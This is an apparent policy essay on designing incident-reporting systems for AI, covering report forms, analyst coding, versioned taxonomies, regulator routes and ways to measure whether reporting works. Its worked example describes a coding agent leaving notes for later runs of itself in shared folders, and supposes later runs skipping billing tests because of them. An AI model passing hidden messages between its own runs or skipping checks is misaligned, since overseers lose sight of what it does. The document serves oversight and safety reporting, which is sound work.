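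A company's lawyers may object to question 3. If an agent later harms someone, that person may be able to obtain internal documents through a court, and an engineer's speculation could look like proof that the company knew. This risk is real, and it varies by country and court. But the files and logs exist whether or not the engineer writes anything, and a company that had them and never looked is not clearly in a better legal position. Asking for innocent explanations alongside the worrying one makes the entry fairer, as does attaching the result of any check to the same record. Lawyers can approve the form's wording once. If they edit every report before an analyst sees it, reports will arrive late and engineers will learn to write less. A company should take legal advice on these arguments in each country where it works.

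Nurses on the Mayo Clinic's wards could record their worry as a number without having to justify it, and question 4 lets engineers do the same. The second half of the question helps people who, like Rocha at NASA, know what they want checked but can't name the fault.

Question 5 is the most unusual. Reporters can answer it without knowing the taxonomy, by imagining how a hurried colleague would label the event. An analyst can then see from the answer which detail to protect. Nobody appears to have tested such a question, and some people will find it puzzling, so a company should try it on a few dozen staff first and drop it if most leave it blank.

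Question 7 covers facts that need a direct answer, such as whether anyone died. Reporters to the US medical device database often mentioned deaths only in the narrative. The question should also cover how someone noticed the problem, because this shows which problems the company's monitors miss.

Only question 1 is compulsory, because a busy engineer won't spend half an hour writing, even though a witness to a robbery might. Someone who writes only two lines has still reported, and an analyst can phone for the rest. The drawbacks are that some reports will arrive without an interpretation and that the company has to employ people to make the calls.

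### A low threshold and a protected route

The company form needs only one rule: people can report anything an AI system did that made them stop and wonder. They don't need to show harm, rule-breaking or proof. The form should also state that a suspicion is enough and that nobody will hold it against the sender if it turns out to be wrong.

Reports should go to a small safety team outside the reporter's line of management, and reporters should choose whether anyone beyond that team learns their name. Unlike a whistleblowing line, this system doesn't require anyone to allege wrongdoing. The evidence for this design is observational. Staff in the hospital interviews held back vague concerns because a formal report would start an inquiry. CSRA's workplace safety guide, *A Guide to High-Quality Incident Information Collection from Interviews*, similarly says that workers won't share information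 with people they don't trust and that blame hinders reporting.

Some people will still not fill in a form about a feeling. They should be able to leave a voice message or ask for a ten-minute conversation. The analyst then writes up the account and the reporter corrects it. This takes staff time, and the analyst's wording may replace the reporter's, so the company should keep the recording if the reporter agrees.

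### The engineer's report

Here is how the engineer who found the coding agent's notes might complete the form.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What happened? | I was looking for an old settings file in the shared folders and found eleven short text files written by the coding agent. They read as if they were meant for the next copy of it. It's allowed to write there and nothing is broken. |
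| 2. What exactly did you see? | One says: "Whoever runs next: the billing tests fail for a known reason, don't spend time on them." All eleven attached. |
| 3. What might it mean? | Maybe nothing. Programmers leave comments like this all the time and it learned from them. Or separate runs are passing each other information somewhere nobody looks. |
| 4. How likely is it to matter, and what should someone check? | 10%. Did any later run open these files, and did it then do anything differently? |
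| 5. What would an ordinary heading leave out? | "Unexpected file changes" is true but misses who the notes are for. |
| 6. Anything else? | A colleague thought it was normal, so I nearly didn't send this. |
| 7. Facts | Started about five weeks ago (estimate), may still be going on. No harm that I know of. Found by accident. |
| 8. Category | None |

The engineer can write the answers in perhaps ten minutes, without having to claim that there was an incident. The answer to question 2 preserves wording that a cautious summary would lose, and the answer to question 4 turns unease about meaning into something a colleague can look up in the logs.

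### From submission to a new category

The software gives the report a number, stores the original text in a form nobody can edit, and sends the engineer a receipt. Within a week, two analysts read the report separately. They read the account before they see the category the reporter chose, any label suggested by software, or each other's codes. Each may assign several codes or none, and the record keeps both sets. In this example, the first analyst codes what the agent did as "unexpected file changes", and the second finds no code that fits. Observational evidence from aviation supports having experts read every report, but the case for treating disagreement as a sign of novelty rests on reasoning alone.

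Most companies get few enough reports that they can afford to have people read them. If two people each spend 15 minutes on each of 40 reports a week, the reading takes 20 hours. Ten half-hour phone calls and a weekly one-hour meeting of three people add eight more, so the whole process needs less than one full-time employee. At 400 reports a week, it would need about seven. A company that can't pay for that could have one person read every report and a second person read only a random tenth, anything the first reader left uncoded, and cases where software codes the report differently from the first reader.

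Machine-written reports need their own queue because a monitoring program, or an agent told to report problems, can send thousands in a night. Some may be useful, so software can group the near-identical ones and show a count, and a person can read one from each group and a random sample of the rest. Sidhu and colleagues want the rules by which monitoring software hides alerts to be transparent and open to audit, and a company should apply the same standard to its grouping rules. If a person uses an AI tool to polish a report, the report belongs in the human queue, provided that the form also keeps what the person first typed or said. Agent-written reports can still enter the human queue if someone lets an agent write and send them in their name, but an analyst who phones that person will soon find out.

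Trivial reports from people are a smaller problem than they seem, because an analyst can close a report about a misspelt menu in a minute. If one team sends dozens of such reports, it may need a better way to report ordinary bugs.

Codes work best as several short lists instead of one long tree, because a novel observation then stays in the statistics even if one entry is empty or disputed. Frase and Dixon call this use of separate lists a faceted taxonomy. One list covers what the system did, another which system it was, another the harm and another how someone noticed. The analysts disagree about the engineer's report only on what the system did. The report has an entry in each of the other lists, including "none known" for harm, so it still counts towards the monthly totals for that agent.

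Every code carries the version number of the taxonomy it came from, as in "unexpected file changes, version 3". This largely answers the objection that a changing taxonomy ruins comparison. Suppose version 3 has 120 reports a year under that heading, and version 4 adds a category for notes addressed to other runs of an agent. Analysts find 30 old reports that belong in the new category, 18 from "unexpected file changes", 7 from "data leak" and 5 from "other". A chart drawn from version 4 alone would show unexpected file changes falling from 120 to 102, a 15% drop caused only by the recoding. If each record keeps both codes, the chart can continue the version 3 line at 120 and start a line for the new category at 30.

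For a year after each revision, new reports should get codes from both the old and new versions. Software can assign the old codes while a person checks a sample. This adds work, and comparisons across many revisions will still be rougher than with a list that never changed. Comparing companies is harder still unless they share a taxonomy. Sidhu and colleagues propose making reports available in a machine-readable format so that others can apply finer taxonomies to them, which would let an outside body code several companies' reports by the same rules. They leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A database that keeps one record per report and links the records that share a cause allows either count.

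Once a week, people read every report that has no code for what the system did, every report filed under "other", every report on which the analysts disagreed, and a random sample of the rest. The sample helps catch reports that were filed too readily under an existing heading. When the engineer's report comes up at the weekly meeting, the team searches for similar wording and finds two earlier reports, filed under "data leak" and "other". The team gives all three a provisional tag the same day.

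Whether the tag should become a category is a separate decision. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) has a rule for a related task, grouping incidents found in testing. Two incidents belong together if the same concrete measure would detect or prevent both, and apart if preventing one would leave the other uncaught. A company could prevent most unexpected file changes by limiting where the agent may write, but the agent could still leave notes in the folders where it has permission. Clearing those folders between runs would keep the notes from later runs, but it wouldn't keep an agent from overwriting someone's work. By this rule, the notes need their own category.

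The rule is reasonable, but it works only once somebody can name a remedy, which may take months for a new kind of problem. Until then, the provisional tag keeps related reports grouped. The same source warns against vague labels such as "confusion". The advice also holds for tags, since a vague one would soon be attached to unrelated reports.

Within two weeks, the team sends the engineer the codes, a one-sentence summary and an explanation of what someone checked, and asks whether the summary misses the point. If the logs show that two later runs opened the notes and then skipped the billing tests, the team tells the engineer this and adds that nobody yet knows whether it is a hazard. If the check finds nothing, the team should still explain what it looked at. In surveys, some health workers give lack of feedback as a reason for not reporting, which is observational evidence for replying.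 The suggestion to ask the reporter to correct the coding is based on reasoning rather than on these surveys.

### What a regulator should change

A regulator can fine companies, so it can't adopt the company form unchanged. If the law required companies to report anything that made an engineer wonder, no company could be sure it had complied, and many would file reports just to protect themselves, as banks do. The legal duty should therefore stay narrow, with a clear definition and a deadline. The form should start with fixed fields for the date, the system, the harm and the part of the definition that applies. Questions 1 to 6 can follow, since a serious incident may also have features nobody foresaw.

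Alongside this duty, the regulator should open a voluntary route for observations below the threshold, using the same first six questions and accepting reports from company staff, outside researchers and the public. Frase and Dixon call this mixture hybrid reporting. Their example is the suspicious activity report, which banks must file under certain conditions and may file about anything else they find suspicious. They also describe the weaknesses of each kind of reporting. Mandatory reporting is inflexible, and criteria that are too broad bring in reports of little value. Voluntary reporting leaves gaps, partly because organisations withhold what would hurt them. Reports from citizens are likely to catch unexpected harms, but they are the messiest and seldom show how the harm came about. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but the weaknesses differ enough that the routes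 should complement each other.

The two routes need different staff and should preferably be run by different organisations. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems, because fines deter people from reporting voluntarily. The voluntary route should therefore guarantee that nobody will use a report to punish the person or company that sent it, while leaving the regulator free to act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

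That guarantee creates a loophole, because a company could describe a serious incident as an observation, send it by the voluntary route and claim protection. The rules have to state that a voluntary report never satisfies the legal duty to report, and that the staff who receive one will tell the sender if the duty seems to apply. A company would then gain little from voluntary reports, whether it sent thousands of trivial ones or a single good one, so most of the useful reports may come from individuals.

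Those people need different forms. Wei and Heim describe two ways to provide them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, while MedWatch, the US system for medicines, is a single system with several formats. A single system seems better for AI, because a customer's report and an engineer's report may concern the same model and should be kept together. Each group could still have its own format, and a customer might see only questions 1, 3 and 6, in plain language. According to Sidhu and colleagues, little work has been done on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report, so a regulator would have to test the wording. The effort may be worthwhile. In an emergency department study cited by Wei and Heim, staff identified new incidents most often, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers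 found others.

A form open to the public will attract campaigns, and an organised group could send 10,000 copies of one complaint. Grouping identical reports makes the copies manageable, and asking people to confirm an email address or phone number deters some automated submissions, though it also deters people who want to stay anonymous. A regulator can't promise to investigate every report from the public, but it can send a receipt, let people use their report's number to check what happened to it, and publish a short monthly list, without company names, of observations that the staff who read the reports found new. Some entries could still identify a company, so the regulator will have to delay them or keep them vague.

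### Measuring whether it works

The number of reports is a poor measure of success because it rises with worry, publicity and automation as well as with openness. A better way to measure success is to track observations through the process and find where they disappear.

A company can run a seeded test, in which people outside the safety team write realistic reports of things the taxonomy doesn't cover and mix them with the real ones. The company then measures how many the analysts mark as new and how long that takes. Analysts should know that the tests exist but not which reports they are, and the company must remove the test reports before it counts real incidents. If the analysts catch 16 of 20, the rate is 80%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A company should combine a year of results before drawing conclusions.

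Invented test reports are easier to handle than real reports of unforeseen problems, because whoever wrote them had already foreseen the problem. Old reports are therefore a useful supplement. A new analyst who doesn't know the case can read the first report of a hazard that later got its own category, using the taxonomy as it stood on the day of the report.

The second measure is the time from the earliest report that belongs in a new category to the creation of that category. If the first engineer filed a report on 3 March, the third filed one on 20 April, and the category was created on 1 June, the total is 90 days. For the first 48 days the company was waiting for more evidence, and for the other 42 it had three reports but no category. The company should try to shorten the second period. Staff could game this measure by creating categories for everything, so the company should also track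 how many new categories still receive reports a year later.

The company can test whether the coding preserves what reporters meant. A colleague reads only the codes and summaries of 50 records and writes down what each reporter was concerned about. Another person then compares those answers with what the reporters wrote under question 3. This tests directly for the loss that the engineer predicted under question 5. The company should also check how often two analysts give the same report the same codes, since they can use each code equally often overall and still disagree about many reports.

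The numbers from question 4 become useful once outcomes are known for some of the reports. If engineers put 10% on 200 reports and about 20 turn out to matter, their estimates are well calibrated, and a team can use them to decide what to check first. If only two matter, the form is still collecting worries, but the team should give the estimates less weight. The company should keep a separate tally for each kind of worry.

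All of these measures begin with a report, so they miss the people who never sent one. To reach them, a company can start with problems that its monitors or customers found, and ask nearby staff whether they had noticed anything earlier and what they did about it. It could also leave a harmless oddity in a shared folder and count how many of the people who open it report it. Staff often resent similar tests that use fake phishing emails, so the company should announce beforehand that it will run such tests, and must never record who failed to report, or it will damage the trust the form depends on.
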